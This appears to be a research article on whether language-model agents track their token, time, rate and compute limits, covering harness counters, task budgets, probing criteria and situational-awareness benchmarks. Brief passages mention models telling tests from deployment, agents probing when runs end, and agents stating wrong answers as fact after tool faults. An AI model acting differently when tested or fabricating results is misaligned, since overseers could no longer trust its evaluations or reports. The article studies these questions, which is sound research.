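# Measuring whether language-model agents know their own token, time and compute limits

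## The limits an agent runs under and what it can see of them

A language-model agent is a language model that works at a task over many steps. It reads a text and writes a continuation, which can include requests to use a tool, such as to run a search, edit a file or execute a command. Other software, which engineers call the harness, carries out the request, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who defines the harness as "the collection of instructions and tools". The harness usually also stops the agent when it exceeds a limit on resources such as tokens, time or compute.

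Every agent runs under limits on tokens, tool calls, time, request rate or compute that end or slow the run when the agent reaches them. An agent that misjudges these limits may run out halfway through an edit and leave broken files, or stop early with most of its allowance unused. A model might keep some internal record of how much it has left, or it might only react to what the harness writes into its context. Telling these apart is hard, and the first step is to list the limits and the information about them that a model could read.

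Take an agent whose model can handle 200,000 tokens of text at once. It has used 150,000, and its task will take another 40,000. Its remaining allowance, meaning the limit minus what it has used so far, is 50,000 tokens. Its remaining need, meaning what it will still use before it finishes, is 40,000. So it will make it, with 10,000 to spare. The two quantities move separately. If the user asks for one more feature, the need may rise to 70,000 while the allowance stays where it was. If the operator moves the job to a model with more room, the allowance grows and the need stays the same. An agent could estimate one of them well and have no idea of the other. (Some papers write "remaining budget" for the remaining need, which makes the two easy to mix up.)

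### Limits counted in tokens

Tokens are the chunks, usually a few characters long, in which a model reads and writes text. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the example agent has roughly 100 pages of work ahead of it. The number of tokens per page varies between models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into more tokens than its predecessor did.

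The context window is the most basic token limit. It covers all the text a model can refer to while writing, including what it is writing. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in the request counts towards it, including instructions, messages, tool results, images and tool definitions, as does the model's output, including its reasoning. The provider's servers enforce the limit. If the example agent opened a 60,000-token log file, its next request would hold at least 210,000 tokens, and the server would reject it with an error. If the input fits but the model reaches the limit while writing, the output stops on Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onwards, and the calling program receives a code that gives the reason.

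Many harnesses compact the conversation before that happens, replacing its earlier parts with a summary. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* for its coding agent, Codex, includes a token threshold that triggers this automatically, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also does it automatically near the limit. An agent in such a harness loses some detail when its window fills, but it gets more room and the run continues.

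Window size also depends on where a model runs. Claude Opus 4.8 has a window of a million tokens through Anthropic's API, but 500,000 in the chat app on paid plans. A mid-2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows* listed its window as 200,000 tokens on Microsoft's Foundry platform. Memorised specifications would therefore not be enough for a model to identify which window applied.

A separate cap limits the length of a single response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Developers can set a lower output cap for each request. When a response reaches the cap, the server cuts it off, even mid-sentence, and reports this to the calling program.

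Reasoning budgets cap the tokens a model spends thinking before it answers. In 2025 Anthropic let developers set a maximum number of reasoning tokens, which had to be smaller than the cap on the whole response. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reject that setting and take an effort level instead, which doesn't specify a number of tokens. In other cases, the serving software can enforce the budget. A user of vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, needed a budget because the model sometimes spent its entire output allowance on reasoning and never produced the data it was supposed to extract. The user's forum post, *thinking_token_budget silently ignored*, reports that the cap had no effect. Experiments that depend on such a cap could have the same problem.

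### Limits on steps, time, rate and money

The harness counts tool calls, or steps, and can end the run at a fixed number. Some harnesses let the agent wrap up first. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, the documentation of a third-party harness, describes a default mode that gives an agent one final turn to save its work and write a summary when it reaches its step cap or has 20% or less of its budget left.

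A time limit can apply to a single operation, as a timeout, or to the whole run, as a deadline. By default, Codex times out a tool call to an external server after 60 seconds. A deadline doesn't have to count all elapsed time. Docker's agent runtime, for example, limits the time per session but counts only the time its agents spend working.

Rate limits cap how fast requests may arrive, and the provider enforces them by rejecting requests. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes separate error codes for traffic that grows too quickly and for a temporary overload of the model, and either error may come with a minimum waiting time. The client software waits and retries. A sample configuration in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* allows four retries of a request and five minutes of inactivity on an open connection. Unless the harness records the delay in the transcript, the model's next input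 is the same as it would have been without the delay.

Compute caps on hosted models are mostly spending limits. OpenAI lets an organisation set a monthly spending cap, after which requests fail. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a cap on a single agent session on Anthropic's platform. The platform adds up the token costs of all the session's threads and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap. If an agent runs its own programs, the operating system or a job scheduler may also kill any that exceed their limits on memory or processor time.

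### What reaches the model

A model takes in text, and often images. It has no clock, no fuel gauge and no view of the machine it runs on. That leaves four ways for it to learn of a limit during a run:

- Its instructions may state one ("you have 30 tool calls").
- The harness or the server may insert a counter, a line that says exactly how much the agent has used or has left.
- It may have a tool that returns the time or the amount spent.
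- It may infer something from the length and content of its own transcript.

An agent using the fourth route can at best work out how many tokens it has used. The example agent could in principle estimate that its transcript is about 150,000 tokens long, though models' estimates of token counts are often poor. But it can't tell from the transcript that its limit is 200,000, so it needs a second source for that number.

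Even the record of what an agent has used can be incomplete or wrong. After a compaction, the transcript is short even though the agent has used many tokens. On some older Claude models, the server removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so tokens that the user paid for no longer appear in the transcript. Docker's runtime keeps its budget counters only in memory, so a restart resets them to zero, and an agent that resumes the stored conversation would have its full history but an unused budget.

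Time is harder for an agent to track than tokens, because a transcript need not contain any durations. *Time-Aware Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that fetches documentation it had already fetched thirty seconds earlier. Counting tokens does not help much, because a model's output speed depends on hardware, load and what the customer pays for. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 with up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, and OpenAI announced a mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that runs up to 14 times faster than standard. If the standard speed were 50 tokens a second, the example agent's last 40,000 tokens would take about 13 minutes, compared with a little over 5 minutes at 2.5 times that speed and less than one minute at 14 times. If the prompt is the same in each case, the model cannot tell from it which speed applies.

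### Anthropic's counter and its task budgets

Anthropic documents a counter for the context window, called "context awareness". The server states the total, 200,000 tokens, in the system prompt (the standing instructions) of every request. After each tool call, it adds a line with the tokens used, the total and the remainder. For the example agent, that line would show usage as 150000/200000, with 50000 remaining. Developers don't switch this on or write the lines themselves.

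The counter shows how many tokens the agent has left but doesn't show how many the task will take. It also isn't updated between tool calls, so if the agent now reasons for 8,000 tokens before its next call, the latest figure in its text will still be 50,000 when only 42,000 remain.

According to Anthropic's current page, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive the context-window counter, and Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. The mid-2026 version of the page also listed Sonnet 4.6 and said that Claude is trained to use the counter. So whether "Claude tracks its context window" is true may depend on the model and the month. For Anthropic's strongest current models, the claim is false, at least with respect to this counter.

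Those models can instead have a task budget, a separate beta feature that a developer has to request. Anthropic's *Task budgets* lists support for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families, Opus 4.7 and later, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, none of which gets the automatic counter. The developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens for everything the model does in response to one user message. The server then inserts a countdown that updates both while the model writes and when tool results arrive.

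The countdown includes reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text, and it counts each of them once, although the client program may send the whole history again with every request. Anthropic works through a case with a budget of 100,000:

| Request | New tokens counted | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 of reasoning and a tool call | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 of tool result, 4,000 of reasoning and a tool call | 88,200 |
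| 3 | 1,200 of tool result, 6,000 of final report | 81,000 |

A task budget is advice to the model. Nothing stops the run when the countdown reaches zero, and the model may overshoot to complete an action it has begun. The enforced limit is the cap on response length, which applies to each request separately. An experimenter can therefore use a task budget to measure how the model itself responds to a stated limit, without enforcement of that limit affecting the result.

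Suppose the example job moves to Claude Opus 5.5 with a task budget of 170,000 tokens, and all 150,000 tokens used so far belong to the current turn. The countdown, which covers only the task budget, now shows about 20,000 tokens, half of what the job still needs. The model's million-token context window still has 850,000 tokens free.

The countdown shown to the model can also be wrong. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned developers against lowering the remaining budget themselves while also resending the full history, because the countdown then falls too fast and the model wraps up early. It also said that only the model sees the countdown, which the server's responses omit, so an experimenter has to reconstruct it. It warned that if the budget is clearly too small, the model may decline the task, do less of it or stop partway, which someone reading the log could mistake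 for a refusal on other grounds.

### What other developers provide

OpenAI's Codex has a comparable budget, measured in "weighted" tokens. The code change by rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] rollout budget implementation (2/N)* sets one budget for an agent and all the sub-agents it starts. Each thread gets a message with the remaining weighted tokens at its first request, after any compaction, and whenever total use has crossed another interval, by default a tenth of the limit. In the sample settings, a token the model writes counts as one unit and a token of fresh input as a tenth of a unit. An agent could not work out the remaining budget from its own transcript even if it counted perfectly, because it would also need the weights and the token use of every other thread. Unlike Anthropic's task budget, this one is enforced. A follow-up change, rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] abort turns when rollout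 budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, makes Codex abort the work once the budget runs out.

In June 2026, Codex gained optional reminders of the current time and a clock tool that the model can call at any point. In a sample from *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (Vaughan, 2026), the tool returns a date and a time to the second. OpenAI added similar reminders to its Agents API in October, as an experimental setting that is off by default. An agent that knows the current time also needs the deadline to work out how much time it has left.

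Bernstein begins every message to the agent with a line listing the tokens, dollars and steps the agent has left. Bernstein can also request Anthropic's task budgets for the Claude Code processes it starts, but Anthropic does not support them in Claude Code, so the agent there presumably has only Bernstein's line. A Claude plugin by hesreallyhim makes up for the same lack of task budgets by inserting the share of the context window in use, the rate of use and an estimate of the tool calls that remain.

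ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS writes its token counter itself. vLLM's *Seed OSS 36B* reproduces a sample in which the model interrupts a sum about duck eggs to write that it has used 260 tokens and has 252 left, a total of 512. Because the model generates this count, it could be wrong in a way that a server's count would not be.

A limit can also influence an agent through training, which leaves nothing in the transcript. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's policy, its way of choosing what to do next given what it has read, by rewarding some attempts at a task over others. If the attempts ran under a cap, those that finished in time would tend to earn more reward, and the model could learn a habit of finishing early even when it sees no counter. The OpenAI employee whom Willison quotes says that Codex models "are trained in the presence of the harness", including compaction. From outside,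 such a habit can look like knowledge of a limit. If the example agent does represent its 50,000 tokens but has not written the number down, the place to look is its hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each token and layer.

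## Deciding what would count as representing a limit

If a researcher finds a signal in the hidden states that tracks the example agent's 50,000 remaining tokens, that alone is weak evidence that the model represents its limit, because several quantities in a run change together with every token. The researcher has to specify which quantity they mean, and then what the model must do with it to count as representing the limit.

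Let B be the limit, C_t the amount the agent has used by time t, and C_T the amount it will have used when it finishes. The remaining allowance is B − C_t and the remaining need is C_T − C_t. Their difference is B − C_T, which is the 10,000 tokens to spare in the example. Every token the agent uses lowers both quantities by one, so the difference stays constant as long as neither the limit nor the task changes. Within a single run, anything that tracks the need perfectly therefore also tracks the allowance perfectly, up to a constant offset.

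An agent can still know how many tokens it needs without knowing how many it has left, or the reverse. If an agent has translated 30 of 40 product descriptions at about 800 tokens each, it can work out that it needs roughly 8,000 more without knowing B. It would finish easily under a limit of 100,000, but under a limit of 30,000 it would have 6,000 tokens left, and the harness would stop it partway through the eighth of the last ten descriptions. An agent hunting for a bug with a counter that shows 6,000 tokens left knows exactly what remains, but has no idea whether the fix will take 500 tokens or 50,000.

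### Five claims

"The agent knows its limit" can mean any of five things, and they call for increasingly demanding evidence:

1. The agent's behaviour varies with the limit. For example, it plans shorter jobs under 50,000 tokens than under 200,000.
2. Its behaviour varies with a cue, meaning anything in its input that hints at a limit. It hurries when it reads a countdown or the word "urgent", whatever the real limit is.
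3. It reports the limit, or how much of it is left, correctly when someone asks.
4. A hidden state carries the quantity. A researcher can train a probe, a small separate predictor, to read the remaining allowance from the model's hidden states.
5. The model updates that state as it spends resources, and uses it to choose actions.

Only the last of these amounts to an explicit model of a limit. An agent that satisfies the first has a limit-sensitive policy, a term that doesn't specify what inside the model causes the behavior. Even this requires the agent to act differently before the cut-off, because the harness ends runs sooner under a low limit whatever the agent does.

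An agent can meet a later criterion on the list without meeting every earlier one. It can copy "50,000 left" from the latest counter line into its answer and then carry on as if it had never read that line. An agent could also, in principle, use an internal quantity that it cannot put into words, so a wrong report doesn't rule out an explicit model of the limit.

### Three agents that stop in the same place

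Three hypothetical agents are working on long jobs under a 200,000-token limit. The habitual agent has learned to wrap up after about 180,000 tokens and does so whatever the limit is. The cue-driven agent works until it reads a warning, which the harness inserts once the agent has used 90% of its tokens. The comparing agent keeps a running total, subtracts it from the limit, and starts to wrap up when 20,000 tokens remain.

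All three agents wrap up at about 180,000 tokens, and a thousand logs from each would show only orderly finishes. Each agent might also write that it is running low on tokens, but the habitual one would do so because such remarks usually came at this point in its training runs. Habit and calculation produce the same behavior under the one limit the agents are used to. Telling them apart requires an experiment that varies the limit and the warning independently.

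### How far an agent gets without a model

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) studied an earlier version of this problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, using agents in simulated tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, T. They included the remaining time in the input of "time-aware" agents but not of "time-unaware" ones. Two situations that differ only in the time left look identical to a time-unaware agent, so it can't learn that the run ends at step T. It can only treat endings as random events that might happen anywhere, and how likely they seem depends on what the agent does. For example, the starting position appears to end the run with probability 1/T per step if the agent stays there for the whole run, but appears never to end it if the agent always leaves at once.

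In their simplest example, an agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns a reward of 1 but loses 1 at every further step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. A time-aware agent can learn this, but a time-unaware agent can do no better than never jumping. In another example, a car sits in a slow queue nine slots from an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the run. The time-aware agent learned to adjust its overtaking to the distance and the time left. The time-unaware agents learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position, and these mixtures differed between training runs.

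In a pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent's estimate of its future reward fell correctly as the end approached, while the time-unaware agent's estimate settled at a constant average.

A language-model agent usually has more evidence of how far into a run it is than the time-unaware agents do, because its transcript grows as it works. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the limit never varies, elapsed time is enough, and an agent can measure that itself from the start of the run. A model trained under a fixed token cap could therefore time its finish well from C_t alone. A fixed cap also complicates the search for hidden states that represent the remaining budget, because if B is always 200,000, any state that encodes C_t also encodes 200,000 − C_t.

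The time-unaware agent expects its run to end at random. If the run ends with probability h at every step, a reward k steps away arrives with probability (1 − h)^k, and its expected value shrinks by that factor. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly discount future rewards in the same way, multiplying by a factor γ for each step of delay. A constant risk of termination is therefore equivalent to discounting with γ = 1 − h, and it leads the agent to prefer earlier rewards.

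Suppose an agent can hand in a safe answer now, worth 0.6, or work three more steps for a full answer worth 1. If the run ends first, it gets nothing. Under a constant risk h it should continue only if (1 − h)^3 exceeds 0.6, which means that h must be below about 0.157. With a risk of 0.1 the full answer is worth 0.729 on average, so the agent continues. With a risk of 0.2 it is worth 0.512, so the agent takes the safe answer. Each agent makes the same choice at step 5 as at step 500. An agent that knows its deadline switches to the safe answer when fewer than three steps remain. If the run actually has a fixed deadline, the results are as follows:

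| Steps left at the choice | Agent assuming a risk of 0.1 | Agent assuming a risk of 0.2 | Agent that knows the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | continues, gets 1 | answers now, gets 0.6 | continues, gets 1 |
| 3 | continues, gets 1 | answers now, gets 0.6 | continues, gets 1 |
| 2 | continues, gets 0 | answers now, gets 0.6 | answers now, gets 0.6 |

Suppose the agent that assumes a risk of 0.2 was trained under short limits, and the one that assumes 0.1 was trained under long ones. An experimenter who compares them will correctly find that behaviour varies with the training limit. Yet each agent has a fixed degree of caution, and neither contains anything that stands for the limit or counts down towards it. If runs ended at random at a constant rate, a fixed degree of caution would be the best policy, because the time elapsed would not help predict the time left.

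### Whether competence requires a model

Fixed caution does badly when limits and tasks vary widely, so an agent that copes with enough variety may have to contain a model of what it is coping with. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind about environments. If an agent is good enough at a broad enough range of multi-step goals, its choices alone determine an approximate model of how its environment responds to its actions. If the theorem carried over to limits, behavioural tests could establish that an agent contains a model of its limit without anyone examining its internals.

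The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a light with an unknown probability p. The agent can aim for the light to come on at most r times in 100 pulls, or more than r times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. "More than r" is the better bet when r is low, but the better bet changes to "at most r" as r rises. If a good agent switches at around r = 30, then p is about 0.3.

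The precision depends on how good the agent is. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals it can handle in sequence, and δ the largest share by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in the estimate of p is at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.07. The researchers also proved that nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from the choices of agents that optimize only for the next step.

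The theorem has conditions, though, and an agent's own limits break most of them:

- **Every state must be reachable from every other.** Spent tokens do not come back, and a run that the harness has ended stays ended. One could count the next run, with its fresh allowance, as part of the same environment. But then the agent could finish its job in any later run, and the limit would stop mattering.
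- **The environment's probabilities must not change over time.** If the description of a state leaves out the remaining allowance, the same action leads onwards at step 10 and to termination at step T. Including the allowance fixes this, but then the states are no longer all reachable from one another.
- **The agent must observe the full state.** Without a counter, the allowance is usually hidden.
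- **The goals are of three types: now, next and eventually.** "Eventually" has no deadline, so an agent that takes a million steps succeeds as fully as one that takes ten. The researchers deliberately left out goals such as reaching a state in exactly three steps, which would demand much finer control.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the need for full observation and allows agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. But the proof for partial observation relies on the agent having unlimited time, which lets it pursue these goals perfectly well by acting at random after its first action. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold under a time penalty, and a hard limit is a severe time penalty.

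So neither theorem covers an agent's own limits. A version that did could give the agent a choice between a safe answer now and a full answer k steps away, for many values of k. If the agent chooses well under every limit, it will accept each k up to the number of steps it has left and refuse the rest, so its choices will reveal how many steps remain. But an agent that rereads a counter before each choice would also pass this test. Richens and colleagues say that their own theorem shows a model encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses one to plan. Similarly, good choices under many limits would prove that information about the limit reaches the agent's decisions, but they wouldn't show whether the model keeps and updates a figure of its own.

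### What philosophers ask of a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three criteria for representing a property, all widely accepted by philosophers of cognitive science, into tests on a language model's internal activations. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

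The test for information is whether a probe can predict the property on examples it was not trained on. This test is easy to pass for a limit, because if B is fixed, a probe for the allowance will succeed on any state that carries the agent's position in its transcript. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in vision. A neuron that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about edges, object boundaries and textures, so if carrying information were enough for representation, the neuron would represent all three. The paper distinguishes between information that is present, information in a format the system could use, and information the system does use. A linear probe, the simplest kind, can show that information is present in an easily usable format, but not that anything downstream uses it.

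Harding's test for use is an intervention in which the researcher alters the hidden state so that probes read the property from it with less confidence, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. Changing only that property is hard. If erasing the agent's representation of its allowance also disrupts its representation of how much work remains, the agent will do worse for reasons unrelated to its limit.

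To test for error, the researcher moves a mistaken state towards the correct value and checks whether the output improves. Suppose an operator lowers the example agent's limit from 200,000 to 160,000 tokens, but the hidden state still encodes 50,000 tokens remaining when only 10,000 are left. The agent starts on its 40,000 tokens of work, and the harness stops it before it finishes. If a researcher overwrites the state with 10,000, the agent should save its work and wrap up.

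Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of representation should require the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this requirement out, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider it redundant in the case they study, a model's representation of whether statements are true, because anything that can mark a statement as true can mark the wrong one. Similarly, anything that can represent a limit can represent the wrong limit, so the choice of definition makes little difference here. Errors are still valuable as evidence, because if an agent has a wrong internal figure and goes wrong in just the way you would expect from that figure, habit is a poor explanation.

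Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They show why accuracy is not enough with an example from their earlier work. Other researchers had built probes that seemed to read from a model's hidden states whether a statement was true. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on one set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had presumably learned to detect something that merely coincided with truth in the original data. A probe for the remaining allowance could similarly be detecting position in the transcript instead.

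Coherence and uniformity also apply to limits. A coherent representation of an allowance would be the same whether the counter shows "150,000 of 200,000 used" or "50,000 left". A uniform one would work the same way in a coding task as in a literature search. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a representation should change over time, but an account of limits has to address this because the remaining allowance shrinks with every token. A state that is correct at 150,000 tokens and unchanged at 170,000 only records an old counter reading. The claim that an agent has an explicit model of its limit therefore covers updating the model as well as using it.

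### If the behaviour always matches

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that whether someone believes something depends entirely on how they are disposed to act, feel and think, not on their underlying architecture. He compares belief to extraversion, since a person with all the dispositions of an extravert is one, whatever their brain is like. To avoid the question of whether machines are conscious, he suggests the term "belief*" for systems with the right behavioural dispositions, together with any thinking that can be described in terms of behaviour. On this view, an agent that reports its allowance correctly, plans around it and adjusts properly under every limit, cue and task has a belief* about its allowance, whatever is happening inside the model.

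In a precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan holds that assigning a content to an internal state is always a pragmatic matter, and that the same kind of state might have had a different content or none. If she is right, there may be no fact about whether a hidden state means "150,000 used" or "50,000 left" in an agent that has only ever met one limit.

The sceptic's standard requires agents to match under every test, but the habitual and cue-driven agents match the comparing agent only under one familiar limit. The sceptic's reply is strong when two agents would behave identically in all conditions and differ only in how they produce that behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether an agent will leave broken files behind has no practical reason to care about that difference.

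Researchers can't test every condition. Ten limits, ten levels of use, five kinds of cue and twenty tasks make 10,000 combinations, before any repeats. Evidence about an agent's mechanism helps predict how it will behave in untested conditions. For example, an agent that copies the latest counter line and an agent that adds up its own use may behave the same way in all 10,000 combinations. If the harness then stops updating the counter, only the first will overrun its limit. A researcher who had examined the agents' internals could have predicted this difference.

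## What situational-awareness benchmarks ask about limits

Asking a model what it knows is much easier than examining its internals, and benchmarks of situational awareness already contain thousands of questions that look suitable. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, which include the limits on its current run. For example, a model with situational awareness knows that it is an AI model and can tell whether it is talking to a user or taking a test.

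### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) in 2024. It has more than 12,000 questions in 16 tasks and seven categories, according to Inspect Evals' *SAD*, the documentation of a public reimplementation. Some tasks ask for facts about the model itself or about language models in general. Others require the model to recognise its own text, predict its own behaviour, or follow instructions that depend on what it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a prompt of this last kind, to which an AI should respond in German and anyone else in English.

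A shorter version, SAD-mini, has 2,904 multiple-choice questions in five tasks. In one task, the model is given a piece of text and must choose whether it most likely encountered that text in pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. The score is the share of correct answers, except that an answer in an invalid format receives the average score of a random guess. If a model gets 240 of the 800 questions in this task right and gives 40 invalid answers, it scores (240 + 0.25 × 40) / 800, or about 31%.

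Inspect Evals reran two models from 2024. Claude 3 Haiku scored 30% on the task about stages, where guessing would give 25%. Claude 3 Opus scored 47% on that task, even with a prompt that hinted at its situation, but 95% on questions about how models differ from people.

Newer models score higher on SAD-mini. TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness* web page lists two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 at 85% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79%, compared with 67% for Claude 3 Opus. It lists no models from 2026.

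It is unclear what these scores measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so SAD may partly measure general ability. It also says that models in such studies may be reciting learned responses. On TakeoverBench's list, DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model from 2025, scored 56%, just below Claude 2.1 from 2023. This is some evidence against the idea that SAD measures general ability. It fits the idea that models are reciting quite well, because a developer can train a fairly weak model to describe itself correctly.

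*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a successor to SAD that reuses some of its tasks, tested 18 models on 14,381 questions about four kinds of awareness. On a subset that people also answered, the best model scored 66.8 out of 100, and a group of engineers scored 66.7. The situational part covers causal relations in a text, recognising misuse, planning, and the stage question from SAD. It has no task on tokens, time or quotas, and SAD-mini has none on how much of these remains in the current run. A model could therefore get the top score on both benchmarks without being able to tell that it is about to reach a limit.

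### The size of the window and what is left of it

The length of a model's context window stays the same throughout a run, as long as nobody moves the job, but the amount left changes with every token. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) draw a similar contrast for time in *AgentTime*. SAD examines what models know about their identity, capabilities and circumstances, but an agent in the middle of a task also needs to know how much time it has left.

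A model can answer the first question correctly for poor reasons. It may have memorised the figure from an earlier model's documentation in its training data, which is still right if the context window hasn't changed. Or the system prompt may state the size, as it does with Anthropic's context-window counter, and the model copies it. An experimenter can rule out copying by removing that line, and can expose a memorised figure by running the model on a platform where its window is smaller. The answer key then has to vary by platform as well as by model.

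Neither source is enough to answer the second question, because the model also needs to know how much it has used. But the two questions have nearly the same answer early in a run, and short benchmark questions always come early in a run. SAD-mini's factual questions take about 80 input tokens each, based on Inspect Evals' totals. If a prompt of that length asked how much of a 200,000-token window was left, a model that gave the full window size would be off by 0.04%.

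To separate them, an experimenter would have to ask both questions at several points in a long run. Even then, the agent could read the second answer from a counter, which is a different skill from estimating tokens or runtime without one.

One SAD task is about what a model can influence, and its longest prompt states that the year is 2024. When Inspect Evals changed the year to 2025, the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano moved by less than half a percentage point. The task evidently doesn't test whether a model knows the date, though it can still test what the model knows about its abilities.

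### Limits that nobody states

Some limits become apparent only through events such as a rejected request, a timeout or an unusually slow reply. In September 2026, Von Arx and colleagues reported that agents had tried to learn when their runs would end. Controlled tests could show whether agents can infer a hidden limit from ordinary failures and plan around it.

Hidden limits are common. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI limits each organisation on six measures, including requests per minute and tokens per day, and returns error code 429 when the organisation exceeds any of them. If OpenAI downgrades a request from its priority service to standard speed, it does so silently and records the change in a response field that the model may never see.

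Software often handles rate limits before they reach the model. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a program that sits between agents and the provider, reads how many requests remain and pauses the agents when few are left. In the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), the harness retries a rejected request up to eight times, with growing delays. Agents behind such software don't receive the rejections, so they can't learn from them.

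Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, did let the rejection through. They took 24 tasks, made one tool call fail as if it had hit a rate limit, and varied the error message. Five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, then continued from the same point, three times for each message. The share of runs that recovered depended heavily on the wording:

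| Error message | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds and repeat the named call | 88% |

Agents that learned of the rate limit mostly gave up, while those that got the vaguest message often tried again. But the experiment enforced no wait, so an immediate retry succeeded, and an agent that ignored the limit completely would have scored well. The agents also had no clock, so stopping may have been reasonable, and Xu and Wu note that it matches how clients should interpret a 429 error under web standards. The results show how agents respond to wording, but provide little evidence of whether they can infer a limit.

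Older results also suggest that agents give up when they hit rate limits. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) injected faults into the tool calls of agents doing tasks such as booking flights. The agents passed 93.75% of episodes with rate-limit errors and 98.75% with timeouts, and Gupta observed that rate-limit errors led them to abandon tasks instead of retrying. With 80 episodes for each type of fault, the difference is four episodes, which is too few to support a strong conclusion.

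### Why injected faults don't test for a limit

Gupta's faults occur at random, however many calls the agent has made, so there is no quota to discover and calling less often would not make any given call less likely to fail. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used a similar rule for timeouts, with each retry succeeding with probability one half. Its four agents still reached the right answer in 60% of runs with a timeout, and in 15% they stated a wrong answer as fact. These figures matter for reliability, but waiting ten minutes before a retry would have worked no better than waiting one second.

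In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), each fault happens once and later calls work normally. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) also includes permanent and intermittent faults. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger of the two models tested kept no bigger share of its score than the smaller one. Even a persistent fault would behave like a quota only if the failures depended on what the agent had used.

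Benchmarks that test how agents handle slow replies and oversized requests also give them hints. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents two or three tasks at once and delays the tool results, to test whether they work on another task while they wait. The best of 19 models, GPT-4.1, completed 38% of the task sets. The software tells the agent that a result is pending, so the agent has to schedule its work but doesn't have to notice the delay. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) comes closer to testing batching. In one scenario, a request for messages fails, and the agent earns full marks if it recognises a temporary limitation and asks for smaller batches. The error message mentions recent history, which hints at the solution.

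Experiments with compute caps tend to tell the agent what the cap is. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tells the agent in its instructions that it has one A100 GPU, 8 processor cores and 64 GB of memory, and gives it tools for checking its time and API budgets. In *SkillEffect* (2026), a model is given the exact memory cap for the program it writes. If the program fails, the model gets a report that includes peak memory use and any out-of-memory events. The experiment would test whether the model can infer the memory limit if it withheld the cap and the report and showed only that something had killed the program.

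No published test appears to give an agent a hidden quota on its own use and check whether the agent works out the quota and plans around it.

### What such a test would need

The planning environment in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) may be the closest template for a test of hidden limits. Its agents have 24 turns to complete ten tasks under rules they can discover only by acting. Some resources stay locked until a release time, and some actions fail a set number of times before they succeed. A test of hidden limits would add rules that depend on how much of its budget the agent has used.

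Suppose an agent has to fetch 40 records through a tool that can return several at a time. It has a clock, a way to wait and a way to message the operator. The harness doesn't retry anything, and every failure produces the same neutral message, since Xu and Wu's results show how much the wording matters. The experimenter then imposes one of these rules without announcing it:

| Hidden rule | What the agent can observe | What works |
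|---|---|---|
| One call in ten fails at random | Failures without a pattern | Repeating the call at once |
| At most 10 calls in any 60 seconds | The eleventh quick call fails, but calls work again later | Spacing calls out, or fetching several records per call |
| At most 30 calls in total | The 31st call fails, and so does every later one | Fetching several records per call from the start, or asking the operator for more calls |
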